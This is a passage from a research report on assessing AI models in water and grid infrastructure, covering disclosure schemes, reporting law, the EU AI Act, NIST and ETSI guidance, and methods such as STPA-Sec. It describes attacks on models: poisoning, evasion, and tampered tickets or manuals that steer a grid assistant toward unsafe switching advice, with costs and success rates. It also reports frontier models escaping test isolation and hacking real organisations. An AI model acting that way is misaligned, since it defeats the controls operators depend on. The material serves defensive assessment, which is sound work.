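NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for using the existing system but keeping most model flaws out of it. It compares these flaws to what happens when an attacker sends a database carefully chosen queries. The database works as designed, and the application that let the queries through is at fault. NVIDIA would assign a CVE number to a model only if the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security and the number would help users fix that particular model. It thinks models almost never meet both conditions, with deliberate poisoning as the one possible exception.

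This argument is convincing for weaknesses that all models share. A utility would learn nothing new from a CVE entry for a language model's vulnerability to prompt injection. But the detector's blind spot seems to meet both of NVIDIA's conditions, even if nobody planted it. The detector fails at its purpose, and if the flaw had a CVE number, other plants with the same product would know to check their flow meters.

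*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes adapting the disclosure process to cover "flaws", a broader category than vulnerabilities that would include any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The blind spot would count as a flaw whatever its cause, and so would harmful bias, which the CVE definition often excludes. The weakness is that the definition depends on somebody writing down the intent and scope. If a vendor promises only that its model will "support operators", a tester has very little basis for calling any behaviour a flaw.

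Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also argues that poisoning and evasion fall outside the CVE catalogue, and calls for linking existing systems with new efforts to list AI risks. The current CVE rules are less restrictive than this suggests, since they allow products with backdoors to receive CVE numbers.

A separate system for model flaws would burden small utilities, whose staff would have to watch two catalogues. The flaws used in a single attack could also end up in different catalogues, if an intruder used an ordinary software flaw to reach the sensor feed and a model flaw to go unnoticed. But the existing system is already under strain. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that AI tools are finding many more software flaws, and that the CVE Program has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority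 to number those their models discover. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants described sharply higher workloads and many duplicate or false reports. One speaker stressed that a CVE record identifies a flaw but doesn't indicate whether to fix it first.

Extending the existing system therefore seems better, as long as it assigns numbers only to model flaws that are specific to a product and that the product's users can act on. General weaknesses fit better in CWE and the product's documentation.

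### Reporting an attack on a model

Unlike an incident, which already has consequences, a flaw may never hurt anyone. In 2023, Musser and colleagues found that organisations had few trusted ways to tell each other about attacks on their AI. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend on public reports, and some organisations would rather not look for embarrassing flaws. CISA has since set up ANCHOR-CI, an alliance for sharing information about infrastructure security in general. In February 2026, officials also announced plans for a framework to collaborate on AI security, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026).

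Mandatory reporting would give the US government a fuller picture of cyber incidents. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, and CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024. Under the proposal, organisations would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026).

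None of these duties applies yet. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

As the National Law Review quotes it, the definition covers an event that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system or the information on it. The event must also be substantial, for instance because it seriously affects safety or disrupts operations. AI is not part of this test, which has different results for three events at the waterworks:

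| Event | Would the waterworks have to report it, if covered? |
|---|---|
| An intruder falsifies readings, the detector misses it, and the plant overdoses chlorine | Almost certainly, because of the effect on safety |
| A tester finds the blind spot, but nobody has used it | Probably not, because nothing has actually been jeopardised |
| The dosing model misjudges unusual river water and overdoses chlorine | Probably not, because nobody acted without authority |

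It is reasonable for an incident rule to leave out the tester's finding, which belongs in a vulnerability report. Leaving out the model's own mistake is more worrying, because the plant may need days to determine that it wasn't an attack. The 72 hours start only once the plant reasonably believes that a reportable incident has happened.

Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) reports that critics call the proposal too broad and its definition of an incident ambiguous. They also object that it conflicts with dozens of sector-specific reporting rules. CISA could change the definition in the final version.

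For now, reporting is voluntary for most organisations outside the federal government. On 9 November 2026, CISA introduced a more detailed form with questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders. The form describes attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of methods, so that analysts can connect similar incidents. A poisoned model could fit under hacking or insiders, but analysts would struggle to connect two such cases unless both plants mentioned the model. CIRCIA's proposed duty to preserve records could help if plants took it to include the model's version and its exact inputs at the time of the incident.

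## What do governments and standards bodies ask operators to assess?

Governments and standards bodies have published advice, catalogues of controls and, in the European Union, a law that can help a utility decide what to check when it buys a model. As of November 2026, most of these documents were voluntary or unfinished, and none of the main ones set a minimum standard for how well a model must withstand an attack.

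### The December 2025 guidance, principle by principle

The most direct advice for infrastructure is the joint guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and ASD's ACSC. Its four principles are voluntary.

The first is to understand AI before relying on it. If the waterworks wants a dosing model, it should verify that the vendor designed the model securely. It should also agree on what the vendor, the controller supplier, any company that connects their products, and its own staff are each responsible for. The agencies list ten kinds of risk, most of which can occur without an attacker. For example, a model may become less accurate as the process changes, or staff may forget how to run the plant by hand. Operators should therefore learn to check the model's output against a separate sensor or their own senses, and know what to do if the output is wrong.

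Training of this kind depends on experienced operators, who may be scarce. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, writes in CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure* that many power and water utilities are already losing skilled workers to retirement.

Under the second principle, the waterworks asks whether it needs AI at all. A process engineer might find that a conventional controller doses chlorine well enough. If it doesn't, the waterworks has to find out where the plant's data will be stored, who can see them, and whether a foreign government could give the vendor orders about them. Even measurements that are useful only briefly, such as flow and pressure, need protection, because a model trained on them may retain traces for years.

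Much of this principle concerns the contract, so it needs buyers and lawyers as well as engineers. The agencies advise owners to demand a list of the product's software components, details of where its models are hosted, and control over when AI features are on. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI "can provide improper advice or take inappropriate action". This is broader than ordinary vulnerability disclosure, because it would cover the blind spot in the waterworks' detector even if no saboteur had planted it. Network engineers have to send data out of the plant to the model without giving the model permanent access to the plant.

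The third principle covers governance and testing. The waterworks should test first in rough simulations, then on realistic equipment that isn't in service, and only then on the live plant. It should carry out regular security audits or obtain proof that the vendor does. Security staff should use a catalogue called ATLAS to add attacks on AI to their threat models, and should log who uses the model and what data leave it. Control engineers should decide how poor the model's output has to be before the plant returns to conventional automation.

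The fourth principle covers oversight in daily use. The waterworks should list every AI component and everything that relies on one, and log the AI components' inputs and outputs. The logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that an investigator can tell who or what changed the dose. People should take part in critical decisions. If the AI can change the control logic itself, it should have to involve a person before going further when certain readings or changes of state occur. Safety engineers need to add the model's failures and instructions for bypassing it to their existing procedures, and security staff need to add both to the incident response plan.

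The agencies also tell owners to compare false alarms with "the base rate of true positives". This calculation showed that the detector, despite its 99 percent accuracy, would raise more than 5,000 false alarms a year. It requires statistical training and knowledge of how often real faults and attacks occur, and a small utility may employ no one with either.

The agencies recommend continuously refining models with new plant data, partly to reduce false alarms. This advice needs care because, as Shi and colleagues found, a model that keeps updating itself can come to classify a long attack as normal. The agencies also recommend validating models in simulation before deployment, which might catch this problem if the simulation included attacks.

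The only performance figures are in the fictional generator example. That company caps data collection at 80 percent of its network's capacity and wants a 10 percent improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness, but it requires only that false alarms be "rare". A vendor could describe even the waterworks detector's 1 percent rate that way. The agencies also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require, such as those based on IEC 61508.

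### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding and places its strictest technical duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, as adopted in 2024, AI is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that only forecasts next month's water bills would not be high-risk. The dosing model is harder to classify because its failure could poison people, but its main purpose is to run the process rather than to protect it.

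The anomaly detector may fall outside as well. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A detector sold only to warn of attacks might therefore not be legally required to resist them, while one that also shuts a valve to protect the public might be. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and operators with borderline systems will need them.

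For systems that do count, Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* mentions resilience to errors and faults, and protection against poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. The measures should suit the system's risks and context. Because the duty covers design and development, much of the work falls to the vendor, and the waterworks would depend on the vendor's results.

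The law does not set a number for "appropriate." *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* compares the legal terms with machine learning research, partly to help those developing the benchmarks and measurement methods that Article 15 calls for. The terms can easily mislead because the two fields use "robust" differently. A machine learning researcher would call a model robust if it resists adversarial examples, but the Commission's summary puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A vendor could therefore test a model with worn sensors and missing readings and call it robust in the legal sense without ever trying to attack it.

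These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and, from 2 August 2028, to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

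The EU added the sixteen months partly in response to complaints about cost and vagueness. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the aim as reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with acknowledged implementation problems. The delay doesn't clarify what "appropriate" means, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidelines that the Commission still has to issue on the requirements for high-risk systems, risk management and quality management. By 2 August 2027, each member state must also have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation, where companies can try out AI under a regulator's supervision. A vendor that waits for a sandbox may have only four months before the new deadline to use what it learns there.

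### How a tester and an auditor read one requirement

Suppose the waterworks' contract requires the dosing model to be "robust against manipulation". A machine learning tester would first ask what an attacker can change and what counts as a failure. The tester might count it as a failure if a falsified chlorine reading moves the dose by more than 10 percent. In this invented test, the model fails in 2 percent of cases when the attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.05 milligrams per litre, and in 60 percent when the attacker can shift it by up to 0.5 milligrams per litre.

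The contract doesn't specify which limit applies or how many failures are acceptable, so the tester can't determine whether the model passes. Without any limit, every useful model would fail. A dosing model, for example, has to respond to its chlorine reading, so an attacker who can set that reading to any value can also change the dose. The tester would probably ask for a second sensor or a narrower requirement.

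An auditor would look for evidence that the vendor has dealt with manipulation. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the EU's requirement into yes-or-no checks of roughly this kind. These include whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented, and whether robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions have been completed and recorded. The auditor might also check that the test report covers the installed version and that someone followed up on the failures.

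The dosing model passes the yes-or-no checks whether its failure rate is 2 percent or 60 percent, because a report exists in either case. It could also do very well in the tester's laboratory but fail the audit if the vendor had retrained it since the last report. The auditor would catch this unrecorded change, while a tester who received only the new model might never hear about it. But an auditor without machine learning training probably wouldn't notice that the vendor had tried only old, fixed attacks and no adaptive ones.

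Both could check a requirement that stated the size of the falsified change, the largest acceptable dose error and the share of cases in which the model may exceed that error. But neither should choose those figures, because a water-quality engineer has to say how large a dose error is harmful, and a security engineer has to say which readings an intruder could reach.

### What NIST has finished and what is still in draft

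A search for American documents needs both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" (SI). An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to replace the first term with the second, and NIST has renamed its projects but left its earlier documents unaltered. The abbreviation can also mislead, because NIST's catalogue of security controls already used "SI" as an unrelated prefix. SI-04, for example, is a control on system monitoring.

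NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as final from 24 March 2025. The taxonomy defines terms for attacks and mitigations and gives attacks identifying codes, but it sets no test for a product to pass. If a researcher's report and a plant's risk register use the same code, readers can at least tell that both refer to the same attack.

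NIST's control overlays are meant to turn that vocabulary into actions an organisation can take. An overlay adapts controls from NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53, to a particular use. NIST plans five, for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The predictive overlay is closest to industrial practice, because one of its two examples is a model that reads sensor data, predicts equipment failures and issues maintenance orders automatically. The other example is a model that screens job applicants.

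In January, NIST (2026) released an outline that shows how the predictive overlay would work. Under the "least privilege" control, the organisation would give each user, service, model and data pipeline only the access it needs, which an auditor could check from a list of accounts. Other controls under consideration include penetration testing, records of where components came from, and fail-safe procedures. Some controls in the catalogue leave values for the organisation to set, such as how often to do something, and the overlay could recommend these values. The outline's sample table marks only one of its eleven controls, vulnerability scanning, for such a recommendation.

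The outline assumes that the AI system is of "moderate" impact and that the organisation already has NIST's standard controls for that level. This suits an office tool or a maintenance model that only recommends repairs, but is a poor fit for the dosing model, since NIST's own sample grades for operational technology treat a death as high impact. NIST says it will reconsider the assumption in light of comments. In the meantime, the waterworks should start from the stricter set of controls.

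NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027, if it had the resources. But its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft when it was updated on 20 October 2026.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (preliminary draft, December 2025), or Cyber AI Profile, has a broader purpose. It goes through the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and adds what AI changes about each. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Its examples of systems to secure include power grids that use AI to balance loads, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. NIST planned a fuller draft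 for 2026, but in mid-November the renamed project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

NIST's planned profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure would suit a waterworks best, but it is the least developed of these documents. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced it in *Concept Note* on 7 April 2026. They want it to reconcile the definitions that different fields use and to help operators state their requirements to vendors. It would address old equipment, predictable behaviour, safe failure and resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life. One of their examples is a plant-monitoring system that is hardened against adversarial inputs and raises an alert when conditions move outside its verified range. Functional safety engineers and machine learning researchers would both recognise that as good practice, but the two-page note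 is too short to explain how to verify the range. The profile would also apply NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, and NIST is revising version 1.0 of that framework.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US agencies issued voluntary guidance in October 2026 on isolating the most advanced models during tests, after several companies said their models had escaped and hacked real organisations. The guidance is addressed to AI developers and covers technical controls, independent audits and rules for shutting down a test.

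### ETSI's baseline and the rules of each sector

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems as TS 104 223. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that owners consider them, together with ETSI's guide to AI cybersecurity and its report on securing the supply of data. ETSI has since issued the baseline as a European Standard, EN 304 223. Like most standards, it binds a company only if a law or contract requires it. A utility could cite it in a tender instead of writing its own list. However, the agencies' warning that AI standards mostly suit IT also applies to this one, so the utility would have to add its own requirements for safe failure and manual operation.

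Most binding rules for infrastructure apply to particular sectors, and few were written with AI in mind. US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers and automated systems, and to review the assessment every five years. Operators of the North American high-voltage grid must meet cybersecurity standards. These rules may well apply to a dosing model or a grid assistant, but only as another piece of software in a system they cover.

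| Document | Status in November 2026 | Binding on a utility? | Evidence it calls for | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Final | No | Staged tests, audits, logs | None; owners set their own |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but duties start in December 2027 for Annex III | In the EU, mainly through the vendor's duties | Documented performance and security measures | None; the level must be "appropriate" |
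| NIST attack taxonomy | Final | No | None; it supplies terms | None |
| NIST control overlays | Outline | No | Proof that the chosen controls are in place | Mostly left to the organisation |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | No | The organisation's own account of its outcomes | None |
| NIST infrastructure profile | Concept note | No | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |
| ETSI baseline | Published | Only through a law or contract | Records of security practices | None |

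### Objections from the people who would use these documents

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the Cyber AI Profile. Where AI seemed to change nothing, the draft said that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, reports a complaint that regulated organisations could read this as a second set of expectations that might conflict with their existing ones. NIST prefers to say that it identified no AI-specific considerations for the cybersecurity programme. It also points out that some tasks are the same, since encrypting a model's parameters is no different from encrypting other stored data.

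The new wording removes the apparent conflict but doesn't address some commenters' objection that the phrase hid real differences. They argued that language models bring risks, such as prompt attacks and model theft, that ordinary controls don't fully cover. Others suggested agreeing on minimum standards for what to log, what an agent may do and how to test recovery, which would have given auditors something definite to check.

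Commenters also found the draft's ranking of each outcome as 1, 2 or 3 unclear, partly because the lowest rank was called "foundational", which NIST said did not mean low priority. NIST now prefers to remove the ranks, mainly because priorities differ between, say, a hospital and a shop, and a low rank might make it harder for an organisation to get money for something it considers essential. This is reasonable for a document meant for every industry, but it would leave a small waterworks with one IT employee without advice on where to start, which makes the infrastructure profile more important.

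Commenters also asked who should do what. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), for a session in May, proposes a list of roles for developers, deployers, managers and end users, so that an organisation can show an auditor that somebody is responsible for each activity. It concedes that assigning a role to every outcome could make the profile needlessly complex, because job titles vary so much.

The commenters disagreed about an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into an AI product. Some considered it necessary for audits, while others thought the standards and tools were too immature. NIST prefers to treat it as a supplement to existing software lists and suggests fourteen minimum items. These include the model's version, training data, known limitations and test results, and the documents it searches for answers. The list of documents would be particularly useful for a grid assistant,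 because it would show a security engineer which manuals an attacker might try to alter. Preparing the bill of materials would take the vendor time, and NIST worries that the work could distract from the profile's main purpose.

According to the legal analysis in Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, regulators and plaintiffs may use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for "reasonable" security, although nobody has to follow it. A utility that ignores voluntary documents until the agencies finish them may therefore be taking a legal risk. For example, a waterworks sued over a chlorine overdose might have to explain in court why it had not followed a document that was optional when it bought the model.

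## What would a joint assessment contain?

A joint assessment would start from a harm to the public and connect it to tests of the model, an account of who could attack the model, and a plan for stopping the harm in time. Official guidance calls for most of these pieces but doesn't explain how to combine them. Researchers have proposed several methods that could help, each with a different starting point.

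### Criteria for a working plant

Thapa and colleagues turned the operating constraints from their CSIRO survey into five criteria for judging whether a protection would still be useful in a plant.

The first is detection-to-containment latency, the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until its effects are bounded. It covers noticing the problem, checking the alarm, working out what it means, reaching someone who can decide, acting, and confirming that the action worked. A fast detector can fail this criterion if staff can't work out from its alarms what to do.

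The second criterion is interpretability, which in a plant means helping an operator decide whether to trust a recommendation, escalate it, override it or fall back to another method. An operator using a grid assistant would benefit from seeing the name and date of the manual behind its advice, any limit the action would break, and the alternatives. A chart of which words most influenced the assistant would be of little use for that decision.

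For the third, adversarial robustness, Thapa and colleagues want evidence that the system stays safe under a combination of attacks, such as a doctored document, a dishonest insider and a manipulated sensor. Testing each attack separately doesn't provide that evidence.

Under the fourth, supply-chain risk mitigation, the owner should know where every model, dataset and reference document came from and who can change it, and should be able to restore an earlier version quickly. Records of origin don't prove safe behaviour, since a correctly signed manual can still be wrong.

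The last part of a joint assessment is incident response. Staff should be able to keep the service running by other means while they isolate and preserve the model, its prompts, its permissions and the documents it retrieved, much as they would an infected computer.

These criteria are useful for spotting what a vendor's test report leaves out. But they have no thresholds or weights, so a utility would still have to decide how many minutes are too many. Thapa and colleagues say the criteria are not a complete compliance framework.

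### Putting a price on an attack

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend cost-based threat modelling, which begins with the attacker's budget. The assessor describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change in the whole system, then estimates what the attack would cost in money, computing and people's time. The assessor compares that cost with the likely gain to judge how likely the attack is, then estimates the damage and checks whether a defence costs less than the risk it removes.

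Raff and colleagues sort attacks similarly, combining three kinds of attack (poisoning, evasion, and inversion, which extracts information about the model or its data) with three levels of attacker knowledge and placing each combination in one of four groups. A robust model is an important defence against "realistic" attacks. "Solvable" attacks have other effective remedies, and "unrealistic" and "impractical" attacks are seldom worth defending against.

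Their cost model can also include the price of making a model robust. Let $D_R$ be the extra cost per prediction, $A$ the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of predictions under attack and $z$ the accuracy lost. If all errors cost the same amount $c$, the robust model breaks even when

$$c=\frac{D_R}{Ap-z}$$

Suppose a robust model costs an extra $100,000 a year and makes one prediction a minute, so each prediction costs about $0.19 more. If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate, attackers target 1 percent of predictions, and the robust model is half a percentage point less accurate, the robust model is worth buying only if an average error costs more than about $42. If it is less accurate by 0.95 of a point or more, it is never worth buying under these assumptions, however much an error costs.

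*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) supports the emphasis on cheap attacks. In its tests, the cheapest manipulation still open to the attacker determined how robust a detector was, whatever type of model it used. Strengthening a defence against expensive attacks therefore achieved little while a cheap one remained. Phishing pages are easier to alter than a power grid's data, so the finding is a reason to look for the cheapest attack on a plant, but it doesn't show what that attack will be.

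### Searching catalogues of attacks and risks

Assessors can miss an attack because they have never heard of it. *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository* (Carroll, 2025) proposes using two public catalogues together. MITRE ATLAS, launched in 2021 by the American non-profit MITRE, describes methods of attacking AI under 14 headings, from reconnaissance to impact. The MIT AI Risk Repository, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects risks from many earlier frameworks. It classifies them by whether a person or an AI caused them, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Assessors could use the repository to identify what might go wrong and ATLAS to work out how an attacker might cause it.

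Carroll demonstrates this by searching both for "poisoning". The repository returns three entries and ATLAS returns five techniques, but only one of these techniques is about poisoning training data. The others include intercepting network traffic and manipulating search-engine results. Carroll, the only person who tried the method, concludes that engineers without a security background could use the catalogues easily. The example suggests they would need help, since four of the five ATLAS results could send them in the wrong direction.

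In different places, the paper also gives the repository's size as 777 risks, more than 1,000 risks and 1,520 entries. Both catalogues keep changing, so some of the difference may reflect growth, and an assessor should record which version they searched. A catalogue can't show which attacks matter at a particular utility's site, and it is probably most useful near the end of an assessment, as a check for omissions.

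### Hazard analysis that includes attackers

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which begins with the losses people want to avoid. It treats accidents as failures to control a system properly, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Analysts draw the system's controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive, then look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances.

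William Young and Leveson extended STPA to cover attackers and called the result STPA-Sec. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), STPA-Sec focuses on controlling vulnerabilities rather than avoiding particular threats, because closing one vulnerability may stop several threats. Another group later merged the safety and security versions into STPA-SafeSec, which also links the abstract diagram to the plant's real components.

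*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps in STPA-Sec and applies the method to medical devices that use machine learning. The right-hand column applies the steps to one of the paper's examples, a system that measures a patient's blood glucose and calculates an insulin dose.

| Step | Insulin example |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify unacceptable losses | The patient is seriously harmed |
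| 2. Identify hazards that could lead to them | The patient receives too much insulin |
| 3. Identify the control actions | The model sets a dose |
| 4. Define when an action is unsafe | The dose is high although glucose is already low, perhaps because someone falsified the reading |
| 5. Set constraints that prevent the loss | The pump refuses a large dose unless a second measurement supports it |

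Hallajiyan and colleagues think device makers can manage the first three steps, which depend on knowing the device and how clinicians use it, but need cybersecurity expertise for the last two. In a plant, process engineers could therefore start the assessment, and security engineers could join them at step 4.

Their tool, SAMD, automates part of this work. It finds the technologies named in a device's documents, such as Bluetooth, and looks up the ten most recent matching entries in the CVE catalogue. A language model then selects the flaws that could let someone feed false data to the device and describes how an attack might proceed. The researchers tested SAMD on five devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. They report that 63.2 percent of the vulnerabilities it retrieved were correct and that its attack scenarios were 95.3 percent accurate. Another language model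 judged the attack steps.

More than a third of the retrieved vulnerabilities were therefore wrong, and the figure doesn't measure how many real ones the tool missed. Searching only the ten newest entries would be a serious limitation in a plant, where a twenty-year-old controller may have a flaw catalogued a decade ago. The researchers analysed documents and did not attack the devices or test them in a hospital.

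Other researchers have adapted STPA to learned models without focusing on attackers. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) gives guidelines for applying STPA's steps to machine learning and for including harms other than injury and physical damage. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Qi, Dong and colleagues write that it is unclear how effective the adapted versions are or how widely they apply. Their own version also covers data collection and model training, where poisoning could occur. They compared it with ordinary STPA in a case study of automatic emergency braking.

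### Arguing safety and security together

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It begins with one main claim, such as "the assistant will not cause a blackout", and breaks that claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can check.

A joint assessment would put safety and security claims side by side, so that a reader can see where one depends on the other. For example, a safety engineer may claim that an independent check will catch the assistant's mistakes, but a security engineer has to find out whether an attacker could fool both the assistant and the check. Separate safety and security cases can each look sound and still miss this dependency. The joint assessment should also show where the claims conflict, such as when a login rule that keeps intruders out also delays an operator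 in an emergency.

STPA can supply the claims. *E-LENS* (2025) uses STPA's losses, hazards and unsafe commands to build assurance about AI ethics, so that a reader can trace each requirement to a loss that people wanted to prevent. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a view that companies building the most advanced AI are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, but argues that STPA could still improve their risk assessments. A utility is in much the same position, because finding a dangerous command is useful even if nobody can prove it will never occur.

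| Approach | Starts from | What it leaves to others | Nearest thing to a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thapa and colleagues' criteria | Operating constraints | Thresholds | None; conceptual |
| Cost-based threat models | The attacker's budget | Reliable cost figures | Past incidents and a phishing experiment |
| ATLAS with the MIT repository | Known attacks and risks | Which of them matter at this site | Carroll's own search |
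| STPA-Sec | Losses | How often the model fails | Desk study of five medical devices |
| Joint assurance case | A claim about acceptable risk | The evidence itself | None; E-LENS is about ethics |

None of these works reports a joint assessment on a real or simulated plant. Blakely's study of the sodium facility comes closest. It combined a hazard analysis with tests of detectors but did not assess a whole service.

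### The grid assistant: from the loss to the unsafe advice

The approaches fit together fairly well when applied to Thapa and colleagues' grid scenario. In that scenario, an attacker tampers with something the assistant reads, the assistant gives unsafe switching advice, and a busy operator accepts it. All figures in the assessment below are invented.

Control engineers, safety engineers and operators first name the losses. They might choose a widespread power cut and the death of a maintenance worker on a line that should have been switched off. They should also consult neighbouring grid operators, because the action in the original scenario increases the stress on nearby systems rather than directly damaging a component.

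They then trace how advice could lead to a loss. Suppose three identical lines share 900 megawatts equally, each can carry 500, and the advice is to disconnect one. The other two would then carry 450 each, which is safe. If another line is already out for repair, following the same advice puts all 900 megawatts on the last line, and the protection disconnects it, which could cause a blackout.

STPA also covers advice that is missing, late, in the wrong order or in force for too long. For instance, the assistant might fail to recommend an urgent switch, or recommend opening one line before closing its replacement. Some of these errors can happen without an attacker, since an outdated note could mislead the assistant as badly as a forged one. To cover both causes, the engineers set the constraint that nobody acts on the assistant's advice until a calculation using live line status shows that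 the remaining lines can carry the load.

### The attacker's access and the tests to match

The security engineer lists who can write to the assistant's sources and how much effort each route would take an attacker. Grosse and colleagues found that researchers often assume more access than outsiders have, so the assessment should state the access each route requires.

| Route | Access needed | Cost to the attacker |
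|---|---|---|
| False maintenance ticket | A contractor's account | $1,000 |
| Altered engineering manual | An engineer's account and a way past document approval | $20,000 |
| Tampered vendor advisory or model update | Control of a system at the vendor | $200,000 |

Stricter approval of manuals might raise the second figure to $50,000, but an attack through a ticket would still cost only $1,000. Preventing the assistant from using tickets for switching advice would raise the cost of the cheapest attack to $20,000. That would deter many criminals, though probably not a foreign state.

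Machine learning researchers then test the routes that remain open. Before anyone excludes tickets, the researchers should place adapted attacks only in tickets and report how many attempts they made. They can count an attack as successful if the assistant recommends an action that would overload a line. If the assistant has to name the line and the action in a fixed format, an ordinary program can check this without another language model as judge. The researchers should also try genuine but outdated notes.

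Suppose 40 percent of malicious tickets produce dangerous advice. In a simulator, operators accept that advice one time in four, and the load calculation misses one dangerous action in 50. If the three results are independent, a malicious ticket leads to a dangerous action with probability

$$0.40\times 0.25\times 0.02=0.002$$

or once in 500 attempts. An attacker who can file 50 such tickets has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so staff also need to notice repeated attempts.

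A machine learning researcher who saw only the 40 percent figure would probably reject the assistant, while a safety engineer who saw only the one in 500 figure might accept it. The security engineer might then discover that the load calculation takes its line status from the same tickets. A false ticket would make both the assistant and the check fail, and the attack would work once in ten attempts. Using live measurements from the switches would remove that dependence, as long as the attacker can't falsify those too.

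### Limits on authority, and a race against the clock

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" for high-risk or irreversible actions, which means the owner limits what the AI can do, what it connects to and how much harm it can cause. In this case, the assistant can read documents and suggest a switching order but can't send commands to equipment. A person has to approve each order after the load calculation, and operators can always work without the assistant.

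The team must also show that staff can stop bad advice in time. Suppose switching begins 10 minutes after the assistant makes its recommendation. Thapa and colleagues give no measured response times, so this calculation is only an illustration:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detect the unsafe advice | 2 |
| Validate the alarm | 5 |
| Escalate to someone with authority | 4 |
| Act to cancel the order | 3 |
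| Total | 14 |

The response takes four minutes longer than the 10-minute limit allows. Even a detector that made no mistakes and reacted instantly wouldn't bring it within the limit, because the human work alone takes 12 minutes.

An automatic fallback would change the result. Once the detector raises an alarm, software could suspend every pending order that relied on the assistant and send staff back to their usual procedure. If that took one minute, the dangerous order would be on hold after three minutes, and staff could spend the next 12 deciding whether to cancel it. The software would also have to suspend orders from other tools that had reused the assistant's advice.

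Accuracy still matters because the fallback does nothing about an attack that the detector misses, and each false alarm holds up a legitimate order. With 100 recommendations a day and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, staff would face about one needless 12-minute delay a day. They could probably tolerate that during planned maintenance. In an emergency, the same delay could cause the blackout that the fallback is meant to prevent, so operators need a way to issue urgent orders without the assistant.

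### The argument and its doubts

The team can now write the assurance case. For each claim, it records who supplied the evidence and what could still be wrong.

| Claim | Evidence | Supplied by | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
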